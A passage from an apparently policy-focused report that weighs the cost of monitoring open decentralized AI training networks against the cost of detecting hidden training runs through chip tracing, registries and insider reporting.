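The measures a government could use soonest are also the ones whose reliability is hardest to judge. The available evidence is not enough to calculate what share of hidden runs they would find, so the 20% in the earlier example could be much too high or much too low. The evidence does suggest that they would detect a run with tens of thousands of chips more reliably than one with a few hundred.

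### What it costs to watch the open networks

Anyone can read the dashboards, blockchains and papers for free. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour for a suitable server, testing a new model like Covenant-72B for a full day would cost about $1,200. Testing one such model every month would cost about $14,400 a year, plus an analyst's time.

Measures against hidden runs vary much more in cost. An analyst who studies customs records might cost no more than one who studies Bittensor. A registry covering 20 million chips, with inspectors in many countries, would cost far more and require agreement between rival governments. Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices. That sum, which does not cover installing any devices, is nearly 300 times the annual cost of testing the open networks' models.

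A government that stopped watching the open networks would therefore save almost nothing to spend on finding hidden runs. It would do better to keep one or two people watching the networks and put most new money into tracing chips and giving insiders a safe way to report what they know. Chip tracing and insider reports would help detect a secret run whether it was in one building or spread over 20, so the government would not have to guess which method the operator had chosen.

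Watching the open networks could also help those searching for hidden runs. If a public network trained a model with 10 times Covenant-72B's compute over ordinary internet connections, it would show that the method works at that size. Investigators could then take more seriously a collection of small sites that they might have dismissed as too scattered to train anything important.
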